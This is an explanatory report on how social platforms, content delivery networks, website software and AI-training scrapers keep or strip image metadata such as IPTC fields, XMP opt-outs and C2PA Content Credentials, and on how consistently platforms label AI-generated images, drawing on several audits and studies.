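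| Spring 2019 | IPTC | Reference photograph | Flickr, "Save As" and download | No XMP in the saved copy; the download was the original |
| Spring 2019 | IPTC | Reference photograph | Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive | The original file |
| 2020 | Citizen Evidence Lab | Photographs | WhatsApp, as picture or as document | Little or nothing as a picture, EXIF as a document |
| 2025 | Straight Arrow News | Photographs | XChat beta, sent between users | EXIF, including location |
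| October 2025 | The Washington Post | One Sora video | Eight platforms, default settings | No Content Credentials |
| January 2026 | The Decoder | A Sora video | Sora's own site, "Save as" and download button | Credentials only with the download button |
| September 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | 17 AI images and videos | Four platforms, standard settings | Few original signals apart from those read by Google's and OpenAI's tools; TikTok added its own |

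The table does not show a trend, because the testers were looking for different things. IPTC looked for captions and credits in photographs, while the Post and Rijsbosch et al. looked for signs of AI in generated files. None measured whether a training opt-out survives. The closest evidence is from 2019, when copies saved from Facebook and Flickr had lost all XMP data. Either company may have changed its software since.

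The samples are also small. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 59 uploads but retrieved at most 42 files, because the ordinary interface let them download only videos from Instagram, only images from X, and both from TikTok. The 42 include eight videos retrieved through YouTube's tools for creators. They used one account over a short period, which they acknowledge may have affected the results. Indicator's audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 generated images and videos, but it examined labels, not metadata in the files.

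Image size can also affect how a platform processes an image. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) shared 60,000 real and generated images on each of Facebook, X and Telegram to test how well detectors could still recognise the fakes. Facebook shrank images wider than 720 pixels to that width, X did the same at 1,200 pixels, and Telegram limited the height to 800 pixels. The flood picture, at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, would therefore shrink to 720 by 540 on Facebook, 1,200 by 900 on X and about 1,067 by 800 on Telegram. But X neither resized nor compressed images of 768 by 768 pixels or less. *TrueFake* measured picture quality, not metadata, so it doesn't show whether X keeps the metadata of these small images. If it does, a tester who uploads a small image would see more metadata survive than a photographer who uploads a full-size one.

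Dell'Anna and colleagues also used the platforms' programming interfaces, and the ordinary apps may process pictures differently. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace generated images to the model that made them, gives more detail than most studies about how images were uploaded and retrieved. On WeChat, the researchers pasted images into a chat and avoided the app's "File" and "Original" modes. On Facebook, they retrieved their images with "Download Your Information", a function that exports a user's own data. The exported file may differ from the one another user would save from the page, so two accurate tests of Facebook could produce different results.

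All these results also go out of date, usually without notice, as the changes at Facebook between 2016 and 2019 and at TikTok since October 2025 show. Rijsbosch and colleagues call their findings a snapshot because platforms often change their policies and detection methods.

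## How platforms turn signals into AI labels, and how often they fail

A platform can label an AI-generated picture and still delete the information that identified it, because its software can read that information in the upload before making smaller copies without it. Tests of what survives in saved files therefore cannot measure how often platforms label AI content.

The robot picture gets a label from the mark in its file only if four steps succeed. Bing Image Creator has to mark the file. The mark has to stay in the file until someone uploads it, and it is lost if that person posts a screenshot instead. The platform's software has to detect and read marks in that format. Finally, the app has to show viewers a label. Platforms sometimes skip this last step. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception,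 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

Platforms can also label posts without relying on a mark in the file. The uploader can declare that a post is AI-made, or the platform can run a detection model on the picture.

### What the platforms promise

Meta puts an "AI info" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts when it finds a signal that AI created them. If the signal indicates that AI was only used to modify the post, the information appears in the post's options menu instead, according to Meta's help page. Meta may require users to declare photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally, and may penalise those who don't. This rule covers songs with AI-generated vocals but not still images. If the person who posts the robot image on Instagram doesn't disclose that AI was used, the label depends on what Meta's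 systems find.

TikTok requires people to label realistic AI-generated content. It accepts a hashtag sticker or a line in the description instead of its official label, according to a comparison of platform rules in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report from the research group AI Forensics (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). TikTok may also label posts that it identifies as wholly generated or significantly edited with AI. It identifies them using detection models and Content Credentials, and in November 2025 it was also testing an invisible watermark (TikTok, 2025).

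TikTok said then that these efforts had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026, C2PA put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content. Neither figure shows what share of its AI content TikTok labels, because neither comes with a count of unlabeled AI content.

Viewers who click the Content Credentials icon on a LinkedIn picture can see who made it, when, with which tools, and whether AI made any part of it, according to Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs*. The icon also appears on photographs that have credentials but involve no AI, so viewers have to click it to learn whether AI was used.

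On YouTube Shorts, the label usually reads "modified or synthetic content" and appears in the expanded description, where few viewers are likely to see it. YouTube displays it more prominently on some videos about sensitive subjects. Kuipers (2025) points out in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, that viewers can't tell whether the creator or YouTube added the label.

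Pinterest labels images using the IPTC field and some C2PA manifests. X, then called Twitter, helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative, but Indicator did not include X in either of its audits of AI labels.

Labels can also disappear on some versions of a service. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's website did not show the AI label, and that the app often hid it behind a second click.

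### The two Indicator audits

For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

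For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had become more consistent about adding C2PA metadata to its output.

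These rates probably overstate how well platforms catch AI content in general. The second audit used generators from three large companies that support industry marking standards, and Indicator did not try to evade detection. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can choose a tool that adds no mark.

Ordinary posts often get labels because their creators disclose that they used AI. Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #health and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and about half of those had a label. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, three of which (23%) had a label. The team identified AI content by hand, and convincing AI videos are easier to miss without a label, so the true labelled share may be lower.

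Kuipers collected over 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos through AI-related hashtags. On TikTok, creators had added most of the labels, and very few appeared to come from the platform. TikTok's labeling rate among real posts in 2025 therefore depended more on users disclosing AI use than on the platform's ability to read files.

### Marks that platforms did not read

Many of the failures in March had nothing to do with stripping. IPTC compared Indicator's results with the way each generator marks its files. OpenAI and Google put IPTC's Digital Source Type value inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI writes the same value in the ordinary IPTC field in XMP. IPTC's analysis suggests this pattern for three of the platforms:

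| Platform | OpenAI (C2PA) | Google (more complex C2PA) | Meta AI (IPTC field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled |
| Instagram | Missed | Missed | Some labelled |

Instagram recognised some of the Meta AI images that Indicator posted, and Pinterest labelled them too, so the images still had their marks when Indicator posted them. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them, and IPTC infers that these platforms don't check the IPTC field. Instagram apparently checked that field but ignored C2PA.

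If each generator supplied a third of the files, a platform that recognised two of the three would score 67%, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did. Unread formats would then explain all of their failures, but not all of Instagram's. Instagram's 105 images would include 35 from Meta AI, and it labelled at most 15, so at least 20 failures would need another cause. The upload device may be one, since Indicator found that it affected whether a post got a label.

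Nominal support for a standard also doesn't guarantee that AI labeling works. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software could handle OpenAI's simpler manifests but not Google's. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, yet its own generator did not seem to add Content Credentials.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both the IPTC field and a manifest. Again assuming equal shares, Pinterest could reach 100% if Google added the IPTC field, and LinkedIn could do so if Meta AI added a manifest that LinkedIn could read. Neither platform would have to change its software. This looks like the easiest improvement, because the generators already produce the information and would only have to write it in a second format.

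Quinn told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and lack only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, accepted that there may be real technical obstacles but wanted companies to name them so that others could help. For images, the March results favour Quinn's view, since each kind of mark was readable by at least one large platform.

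### Coverage as the product of four rates

Coverage is the share of AI-made posts that get a label. For labels that depend on a mark in the file, it is the product of the success rates of the four steps:

coverage = marked × survived × read × shown

Each rate applies only to the posts that passed the previous step. Suppose that generators mark 80% of AI-made posts and that 90% of those marks survive until upload. Suppose also that platforms read 50% of the surviving marks and show a label for 90% of the ones they read. Coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%, even though three of the four rates are 80% or higher.

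Out of 1,000 AI-made posts, 200 never had a mark and 80 lost theirs before upload. The platform failed to read the marks on 360, and read the marks on another 36 but didn't label them. It labeled the remaining 324.

In this example, coverage would rise only to 36% if every mark survived until upload, and a perfect display rate would have the same effect. If platforms read every mark they received, coverage would double to 65%. Preserving more metadata would add few labels on the first platform as long as its software did not read half of the marks that arrived.

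Preservation matters much more when a picture moves between platforms. If someone saves the robot picture from a platform that has removed its mark and uploads it to LinkedIn, the survival rate for that second upload is zero, so coverage through this route is also zero, however well LinkedIn reads manifests.

Uploader declarations and detection models can identify some of the AI-made posts that still lack labels, though uploaders with the most to hide are the least likely to declare anything. If uploaders declared 20% of AI-made posts, independently of whether the posts already had labels, 135 of the 676 unlabelled posts would gain one, and coverage would rise from 32% to about 46%.

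### What to infer from a missing label

The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made can be calculated in the same way as for a file with no metadata tag. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and that platforms never label a real post as AI. If they label 33% of the AI posts, the rate in Indicator's first audit, 99 have a label. The other 201 and the 700 real posts do not, so an unlabelled post has a 22% chance of being AI-made. The table shows the results for other labelling rates, including the 67% that LinkedIn and Pinterest reached in March.

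| Coverage | AI posts without a label | All posts without a label | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 33% | 201 | 901 | 22% |
| 67% | 99 | 799 | 12% |
| 90% | 30 | 730 | 4% |

If platforms label 33% of AI-made posts, the absence of a label lowers the chance that a post is AI-made only from 30% to 22%. Even at the best labelling rate in either audit, about one unlabelled post in eight would be AI-made. In the TikTok search results that Stanusch and colleagues examined, a quarter were AI-made and half of those were labelled, so about one unlabelled result in seven was AI-made.

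The calculation treats all AI posts as equally likely to get a label. Deceptive ones are probably less likely to get one, since their makers can remove the mark or avoid it. A missing label is therefore weaker evidence against AI use in a shocking news clip than in a picture of a robot.

Assuming that platforms never label real posts as AI is also generous to platforms. At 33% coverage, 99 AI posts would have labels. If platforms also wrongly labelled 2% of the 700 real posts, another 14 posts would have labels, and about one labelled post in eight would be real.

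### Labels on real photographs

Wrong labels have caused trouble since Meta began reading AI signals in 2024. That June, a photographer complained on Adobe's user forum that Instagram was putting "Made with AI" on real pictures. The photographer had used Photoshop's Generative Fill to extend a background to fit Instagram's frame or remove a blemish (SK321, 2024, *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*). Photoshop recorded the use of AI in the file, and Instagram gave the photographer no way to remove the label.

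Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September, it moved the label on pictures that its systems identified as edited with AI into a menu, according to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026). This protects photographers from a misleading label, but probably means that hardly anyone learns of the edit, because people rarely click even the labels they can see. Over 29 days in October 2024, people saw "AI info" labels on Facebook more than 380 billion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them about 26 million times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). That is roughly one action for every 15,000 views.

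LinkedIn may similarly distinguish AI-edited images from wholly generated ones. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export with a record of AI editing, the Content Credentials icon appeared in the draft but not in the published post. A wholly generated picture kept its icon. This was one person's test, so a software fault could also explain the result.

Platforms can also apply too many labels even when the file contains no error. Kuipers found that labels often appeared on YouTube Shorts that did not meet YouTube's own criteria for them. Meta has used the risk of over-labeling as a policy argument. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, and its most visible failure in Indicator's audits was applying too few labels, but the photographers' complaints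 show that the risk is real.

### The dispute over Photoshop 2027

In November 2026, The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 for its assignments. According to Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), its email warned that the program's new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could lead to metadata that identifies photographs as AI-generated. The Times says it does not retouch its photographs and makes only minimal colour adjustments. It helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative and still supports provenance metadata. Brinsa reports that nobody has identified a Times photograph with a false label, so the ban was a precaution.

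In August 2026, Adobe's apps began automatically attaching C2PA metadata to files whenever someone uses what Adobe calls a qualifying generative AI tool. Users cannot turn this off. The metadata can record which model the person used and whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it. Adobe cites new transparency laws as the reason for the change. It says its traditional AI features do not trigger the metadata, and that platforms decide what to show their users.

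Photographers may still not know which kind of tool they are using. Photoshop's Remove tool, for example, has a mode that uses generative AI, one that doesn't, and an automatic mode in which the software chooses between them. Suppose the photographer uses the automatic mode to erase a speck of dust from the sky above the flooded street, and the software uses generative AI. The metadata would correctly record a generative edit, and she would have broken the Times's rule against generative AI without knowing it. A platform that then labelled the whole picture "AI-generated" would be wrong.

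Clearer tool choices in Photoshop would address the accidental edit. The false label comes from how platforms display the information, since the file already records whether a picture was modified or generated. Platforms could include this in the label, for example by saying that someone edited part of a photograph with AI.

Brinsa defends the ban because a photographer can check a version number in seconds, whereas identifying every generative function takes expertise. But *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (anoni.net, 2026) notes that generative tools in the older version, Photoshop 2026, may write the same information to the metadata. In November, a professional photographer reported that Instagram had labelled his clients' pictures as AI-generated although they came straight from camera files. He had exported them from Photoshop 2026, which indicated that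 they involved an AI-generated image.

His complaint fits poorly with IPTC's tentative finding that Instagram "seems" to ignore C2PA. Photoshop might also write the AI value in an ordinary metadata field, or Instagram might read some C2PA manifests and not others.

Brinsa also tried to avoid the record in Photoshop 2027. After he used Generative Fill, every JPEG, PNG and WebP file he exported contained it, even with both credential settings turned off. Photoshop warned him only at export, after he had made the edit. Only a BMP file, which cannot hold a manifest, lacked the record. If accurate records keep leading to misleading labels, photographers will have a reason to strip the records from their files before uploading them, and fewer of the pictures that do need a label would get one.

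### Partial labelling and trust

Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in response to the March audit that inconsistent and incomplete labelling could affect online trust in unexpected ways. Viewers might assume that all unlabelled posts are real, which would be wrong for about one in eight of them even at 67% coverage. Or they might stop trusting the labels and dismiss real pictures as AI.

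Findings on how AI labels affect audiences are mixed. Kuipers cites some studies in which people found labelled content less credible and engaged with it less, and others in which labels made people curious and increased engagement. In her own data, most differences between labelled and unlabelled videos were very small, but on TikTok, videos with an AI label had a higher median view count.

That result does not show that labels attract viewers. Creators who disclose their use of AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by having larger followings. Kuipers also found the videos through AI-related hashtags, so viewers probably expected AI content in many cases. View counts don't measure whether viewers believed a video, because people also watch videos they know to be fake.

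Jakesch's concern is about the posts without labels, and comparing view counts cannot address it. Researchers could test it directly by showing people feeds in which different shares of the AI posts are labelled, then asking which unlabelled posts they believe.

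## Content delivery networks and website software

The flood picture can lose its metadata on the agency's own website, before anyone shares it. When a reader in Osaka opens the page, her browser requests a copy 800 pixels wide from a nearby server in the agency's content delivery network. If that version isn't in the server's cache, the server fetches the original from the agency, resizes it, perhaps converts it to a newer format, and stores the result for the next reader.

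The original on the agency's server keeps all its metadata, including the caption, the credit and the training prohibition, so an editor who opens it there has no reason to suspect that readers get a different file. To find out, she has to save the picture from the public page and inspect that copy. She may need to repeat this in several browsers, because the network can send each one a different format.

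### What four delivery services keep

Cloudflare, Fastly, Cloudinary and Imgix all resize and convert images for websites, and all four remove most metadata unless the customer changes a setting.

By default, Cloudflare keeps only the EXIF copyright tag when it outputs a JPEG, and discards all metadata when it outputs any other format, such as WebP or PNG. Many readers therefore receive no metadata, because Cloudflare can choose the most efficient format each browser supports, and does so by default for the images it hosts. Customers can choose to keep more, but Cloudflare describes that option as preserving most EXIF data, including the GPS location, and doesn't mention IPTC or XMP. With that option, the flood picture could keep the location of a confidential source but lose the training prohibition.

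Polish, a separate Cloudflare product, can override the customer's choice. According to Cloudflare's *Polish compression*, it is designed to strip as much metadata as possible, even in a lossless mode that leaves every pixel unchanged. Cloudflare does not guarantee complete removal, because caching can affect what it sends.

Fastly removes all metadata by default. Its copyright option keeps five fields: the copyright notice, creator, credit line, licensor and a link to a statement of rights. According to Fastly's *metadata* page, the option works only when both the original and the output are JPEGs. It drops the Data Mining and Digital Source Type fields, so a customer who chooses it to protect photographers still removes the photographers' opt-outs from AI training.

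Cloudinary strips metadata whenever it transforms an image, unless the web address includes the flag keep_iptc, according to its support staff in *Metadata and File Type support*. A customer in *Transform Image and keep metadata* added that flag and a second one, keep_attribution, and still found no metadata. The likely cause was automatic quality, a feature that picks the compression level. Cloudinary clears metadata when this feature is on because the feature's tools can alter it unpredictably. The staff said keep_attribution should still save the credit and copyright fields. But a publisher in *Metadata aren't preserved with keep_iptc flag* had also used both flags and lost all metadata, because automatic quality was its default setting. Specifying a quality of 80 in the address solved the problem.

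Imgix also blocks IPTC and XMP data by default, but one setting lets both through in four formats, even when Imgix converts a JPEG to WebP. Imgix's *IPTC Passthrough* therefore shows that a network can convert images to a modern format without dropping rights information.

| Service | Kept by default | Ordinary metadata a customer can keep | Output formats for that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | EXIF copyright tag in JPEG, nothing in other formats | Most EXIF data | JPEG |
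| Fastly | Nothing | Five rights fields | JPEG, from a JPEG original |
| Cloudinary | Nothing | IPTC data, if automatic quality is off | JPEG; a customer's test with a WebP original failed to keep EXIF |
| Imgix | No IPTC or XMP | IPTC and XMP | JPEG, PNG, WebP, AVIF |

The Cloudinary test in the table comes from a customer's post, *How to keep EXIF for transformed webp*.

### What website software does first

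A website's content management system often makes smaller copies of the picture before the delivery network receives it. WordPress and Drupal both keep the uploaded file and generate other sizes from it. Drupal normally uses GD, an image library for the programming language PHP, which writes the pixels to a new file without the old metadata. WordPress uses a different library, ImageMagick, if the server has it, and keeps EXIF, IPTC and XMP data in the resized copies. Otherwise, it uses GD and loses that data. Two WordPress sites with identical settings can therefore differ in whether their resized copies of the flood picture keep its metadata, because their hosting companies installed different software.

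The GD image library leaves a comment in the JPEGs it writes. In October 2016 the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, found that comment in 333,000 images, about a quarter of the news images it had collected over two days. GD would have dropped any caption embedded in those files, but the comment doesn't show whether they had one. Only around 10% of all the images collected had metadata that a person had written.

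Commercial hosting can change these defaults again. According to WordPress VIP's *Strip image metadata on upload* (2020, updated July 2026), the company's file system keeps metadata unless the customer asks for its removal. IPTC reported that WordPress 7.0, released in 2026, added support for its Alt Text field, which describes a picture for people who can't see it. This helps accessibility but doesn't ensure that resized copies keep the rights fields.

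Users of Hugo, a program that builds websites from text files, discovered a similar loss by accident. A reply in the forum thread *Resize removes IPTC data?* confirmed that resizing removed all EXIF, IPTC and XMP tags and that the documentation didn't mention this. mod_pagespeed, a web-server add-on that compresses images, now preserves C2PA data by default, though its PNG support is experimental and turned off. mod_pagespeed's *Keep C2PA content credentials through image optimization* explains that the fastest way to shrink a file is to discard whatever a browser doesn't need.

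A publisher has to check both the website software and the delivery network. If Drupal has already made the 800-pixel copy with GD, that copy no longer contains the training prohibition, so the delivery network can't preserve it, whatever its settings.

### Cloudflare's option for Content Credentials

In February 2025, Cloudflare added a setting that preserves C2PA manifests. Allen, in *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images*, said publishers could use it to preserve "the entire provenance chain". Publishers have to switch it on. According to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*, they do this separately for each zone (roughly, a website's domain) when the original images are on their own server, and once for the whole account when Cloudflare stores the images.

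If the agency turns the setting on and leaves the ordinary metadata option at its default, Cloudflare keeps the manifests from the camera and the editing program when it makes the smaller version of the flood picture. It adds a record of its own changes and signs that record with its own key. It discards all other metadata, except the EXIF copyright tag in a JPEG.

The photographer's training prohibition is in XMP, so it disappears even though her Content Credentials survive. It would reach the reader only if someone had also written it into the manifest. A Digital Source Type value that labels an image as AI-generated likewise survives only if it is in the manifest. Images from Meta AI, which uses the ordinary IPTC field, would therefore lose their label even on a site set up to preserve Content Credentials.

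Cloudflare's documentation is less clear about formats. The general rule is that Cloudflare removes all metadata from anything other than a JPEG. But for images it hosts, Cloudflare lists format conversion among the changes it records and signs, so manifests presumably survive at least some conversions. An agency that relies on manifests should test the formats its readers receive.

Fastly offers a comparable option for every output format except JPEG XL. It attaches a manifest only if the original has one, and otherwise sends a warning in the HTTP header. Cloudinary's service covers most common image formats, but customers must ask its support team to enable it. Cloudinary's *Content provenance and authenticity* says that the company adds a manifest recording any change made with its generative AI tools, such as background replacement, even when the original had no manifest.

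### What a viewer has to trust

Anyone viewing a re-signed copy has to trust the signer, in this case the delivery network, to have checked the original and recorded its own changes accurately. Cloudinary says it marks an earlier manifest as invalid if the manifest's signature fails. Cloudflare doesn't mention such a check in the instructions for its setting.

Delivery networks can do more than resize pictures. Cloudflare's tools can change a picture's colours, crop it around the part an algorithm rates most interesting, and use an AI model to cut out the background. If an automatic crop removed a rescue boat from the edge of the flood picture, the street would look abandoned. A viewer who saw only that a well-known network had signed the file might assume the network had just shrunk the picture.

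Cloudinary sorts the changes it makes to a file into two classes. It records a change as "transcoded" if it is on a fixed list that includes changing the format or quality, adding padding, and scaling by width or height alone. It records all other changes as "edited". The distinction is useful if checking tools show it prominently, though viewers still rely on Cloudinary to apply it correctly.

Trust also depends on how well the network protects its signing key. Young and colleagues report that C2PA's conformance programme began defining security levels for signing certificates with version 2.3 of the specification, so that checking tools could tell well-protected signers from weaker ones. They also want the lists of trusted signers to change promptly after security incidents. This matters especially for a delivery network because it may sign pictures for many unrelated websites. If someone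 stole its key, revoking the certificate could cast doubt on pictures it had signed honestly.

### How many web images carry rights information

The claim that only 3% of images on the web have copyright information comes from a 2018 study by Imatag, a company that sells invisible watermarks for tracing photographs. CEPIC's *Only 3% of images published on the web have credit or copyright* (2018) publicised it to picture agencies. The study sampled over 40 million web images, excluding social media and image databases, according to *IPTC Photo Metadata Crawler* (Quinn, 2019). In that sample, 85% had no metadata. Imatag also analysed more than 50,000 images from over 750 editorial websites and found that 80% of these images had no metadata and 8% had copyright information.

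Imatag found some metadata in 15% of its web images, but writers sometimes treat the 3% as the share with any metadata. Secretan, in *Who kills our metadata?*, wrote that only 3% of photographs still had their metadata and that the other 97% had lost all of it. Imatag's study also looked only at finished web pages, so it could not distinguish images that had lost a copyright notice from images that never had one.

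IPTC now repeats the measurement every month on news sites. Its crawler, Metawatch, examines the lead photographs of up to 20 recent articles on each site. IPTC's *About Metawatch* reports that in September 2026, using Imatag's definition of credit, 7.7% of images had credit or copyright information, almost the same as in 2018. The share with no embedded metadata had risen from 80% to 89.3%.

Imatag had also included smaller pictures inside articles and on home pages. Lead photographs are more likely to come from an agency with a credit attached, so IPTC's method should have produced a higher figure even if publishers had changed nothing. This strengthens the evidence for a lack of progress, although the two studies covered different sets of sites.

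IPTC's *Metawatch* analysed 7,350 images from 477 sites in November 2026. It found IPTC data in 9.9% of the images and a C2PA manifest in 0.54%, or about 40 images. It found no IPTC data on 377 of the sites. These results update Imatag's figure for editorial sites, but not the 3% figure for the wider web, which remains a historical estimate.

USA Today had credit information on none of its images in Imatag's 2019 update, but on 95% of its lead photographs in September 2026. The Washington Post's share fell from 31% to zero. The New York Times had no credit information in either year, although it supports provenance metadata. When Secretan asked publishers' IT directors why they removed metadata, the Times cited confidentiality. Others conceded that there was hardly any technical reason, and one blamed "ignorance, worse, negligence".

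The Chicago Tribune's sampled images had no metadata in June, July or August 2026. In September, 47% of them had some, including captions, credits and a Data Mining preference. IPTC thinks the change looks deliberate but warns that it is based on one month of data and could reverse. Across IPTC's first four monthly runs, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

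Metawatch also offers a rough test of how much delivery networks contribute to the loss. IPTC's *CDN analysis* gives these rates:

| Delivery network | Images | Share with any IPTC data |
|---|---|---|
| None identified | 1,772 | 12.8% |
| Amazon CloudFront | 1,013 | 12.5% |
| Akamai | 1,222 | 11.9% |
| Cloudflare | 2,545 | 7.4% |
| Fastly | 749 | 4.8% |

The low rates for Cloudflare and Fastly fit their default settings. But 87% of the images with no identified network also had no IPTC data. If every network matched that group, the overall share of images with IPTC data would rise only from about 10% to 13%. This suggests that most of the missing metadata was either removed by publishers' own software or never there. The comparison is inconclusive, because publishers that use different networks may also receive different pictures and run different software.

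### What preservation costs

Fastly says its own C2PA record adds about 12.5 kilobytes to each image, plus an embedded thumbnail for comparison. That would make a 100-kilobyte photograph at least an eighth larger. On a news page with 40 pictures, the records would add 500 kilobytes, not counting the thumbnails or any earlier manifests. Delivering one picture to a million people would transfer at least 12.5 gigabytes of extra data.

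Signing is a smaller burden because the network can reuse signed files. If it offers the flood picture in six sizes and three formats, it signs 18 files, then serves cached copies to any number of readers. Fastly doesn't charge extra for signing, while Cloudinary counts adding or updating a manifest towards the customer's usage. Fastly is exploring ways to store manifests outside the image, and Cloudinary plans to offer this, so that ordinary readers don't have to download the manifests.

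When the network signs the files, a small publisher also doesn't have to obtain a certificate or protect a private key. A publisher that wants its own signature on every copy must do both and make sure the network delivers its signed files unchanged.

Ordinary rights fields take up about a kilobyte per picture, so they would add only 40 kilobytes to the same news page. They also need no signature or key. IPTC asks publishers to keep metadata on the larger lead photograph but accepts that they may remove it from smaller images to save bandwidth. This is a reasonable compromise for credits, since someone looking for the photographer can open the larger picture. It works less well for training opt-outs, because a scraper may collect only the thumbnail.

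## Scrapers and training datasets

The largest public image datasets for AI training are lists of web addresses, each with a short description, and don't include the images themselves. Developers download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Several programs handle an image on its way from a web page to a training set, and each reads only part of the information available to it.

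The best-known list, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion entries. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how the non-profit LAION built it. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the list. After links to suspected child abuse images were found in it, LAION released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries (*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, 2025). In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) used much the same process to build CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures.

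### From web pages to a list of addresses

The LAION and CommonPool lists both start from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies about three billion web pages roughly every month. Its crawler, CCBot, checks a site's robots.txt before fetching a page. At this point all the location-based signals are available, including the page's tags, the link to the terms of use and the credit line under the picture. The picture's embedded metadata is not available, because LAION and CommonPool use Common Crawl's index files, which describe pages but don't contain the pictures.

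LAION's software searched these files for IMG tags, the HTML that places a picture on a page, and took the picture's address and alt text from each one. For the flood picture, that might be the address of an 800-pixel copy and the words "Flooded street after the storm". The photographer's credit is usually in a caption outside the tag, so the software did not collect it.

When Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool for *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, they found that the address of the page is also lost at this step. Without that address, a developer can't look up the publishing site's terms of use for the picture.

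LAION then downloaded the pictures once to check them, which led a photographer to sue in Hamburg. It discarded very small files and very short descriptions. It also used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to remove about 90% of 50 billion candidates. LAION's servers briefly held the complete files, including any metadata the websites had left in them, but LAION filtered for size, duplication and content without checking for permission.

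For each picture, LAION published an identifier, the URL, the accompanying text, the dimensions, the CLIP score, and scores for sexual content and watermarks. CommonPool adds a hash of each file and the position of any faces. Neither list has a field for the creator, the licence or an opt-out.

LAION's watermark score is an unreliable way to find visible marks, such as an agency's logo across a preview image. Lee and colleagues inspected 1,308 LAION images by eye and found visible marks on 176. At the usual threshold, the score flagged about half of these, and about two-thirds of all the images it flagged had no mark.

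### What img2dataset reads and keeps

A developer uses a downloader to fetch the pictures on the list. *img2dataset*, a free program by Romain Beaumont, one of LAION-5B's creators, can download all of LAION-5B in a week on ten machines. Gadre and colleagues used *img2dataset* to build CommonPool and gave the program to the dataset's users.

The program requests each picture from its address and first checks the HTTP headers sent with it. By default, it skips any picture whose X-Robots-Tag header contains noai, noimageai, noindex or noimageindex. The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the first two in 2022 as AI opt-outs, while the other two are older instructions to search engines. A developer can turn off this check with one option. A crawler has to request a file before it can read the header, according to MDN's *X-Robots-Tag header*, so even a successful opt-out uses the site's bandwidth.

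The img2dataset documentation mentions no check of robots.txt. Malwarebytes' *Is it OK to train an AI on your images, without permission?* describes a "deluge of complaints from site owners" on the program's discussion page. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which covers about 500 news publishers, finds that 12.6% nevertheless disallow img2dataset by name in robots.txt. Only one of 502 publishers used noai or a similar term in a header or page tag, according to IPTC's *noai / noimageai meta robots*. Publishers are therefore putting their refusals in a file the program apparently doesn't check. They could send noindex, which it does respect, but search engines that follow it would also drop the picture.

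After the header check, img2dataset decodes the picture, resizes it and saves it as a new JPEG, by default 256 by 256 pixels with white borders. The flood picture itself would fill 256 by 192 pixels, about 1/244 of its original pixel count. CommonPool's creators kept more detail by limiting the longer side to 512 pixels, but their download settings also blur faces. Finally, img2dataset packs the results, normally 10,000 pictures at a time, with a small text file for each.

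That text file contains the address, the caption, the dimensions and the picture's EXIF data, which img2dataset extracts by default and which can include the GPS position of the flooded street. The documentation lists no field for IPTC, XMP or C2PA data, so at the default settings the photographer's training prohibition and the manifest presumably disappear when the program writes the new JPEG. They would survive if the developer turned off all re-encoding, but the documentation recommends this only to people who plan to process the pictures with another program and have plenty of storage.

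The EXIF copyright tag can also reach training datasets. Lee and colleagues found it filled in for 1.09 million of 47.7 million CommonPool pictures with English captions, or 2.3%. Cloudflare keeps the tag in JPEGs by default, which may make it the embedded rights signal most likely to reach a dataset. But it usually only states who owns the picture, so a developer can't infer from it that the owner refuses to allow training.

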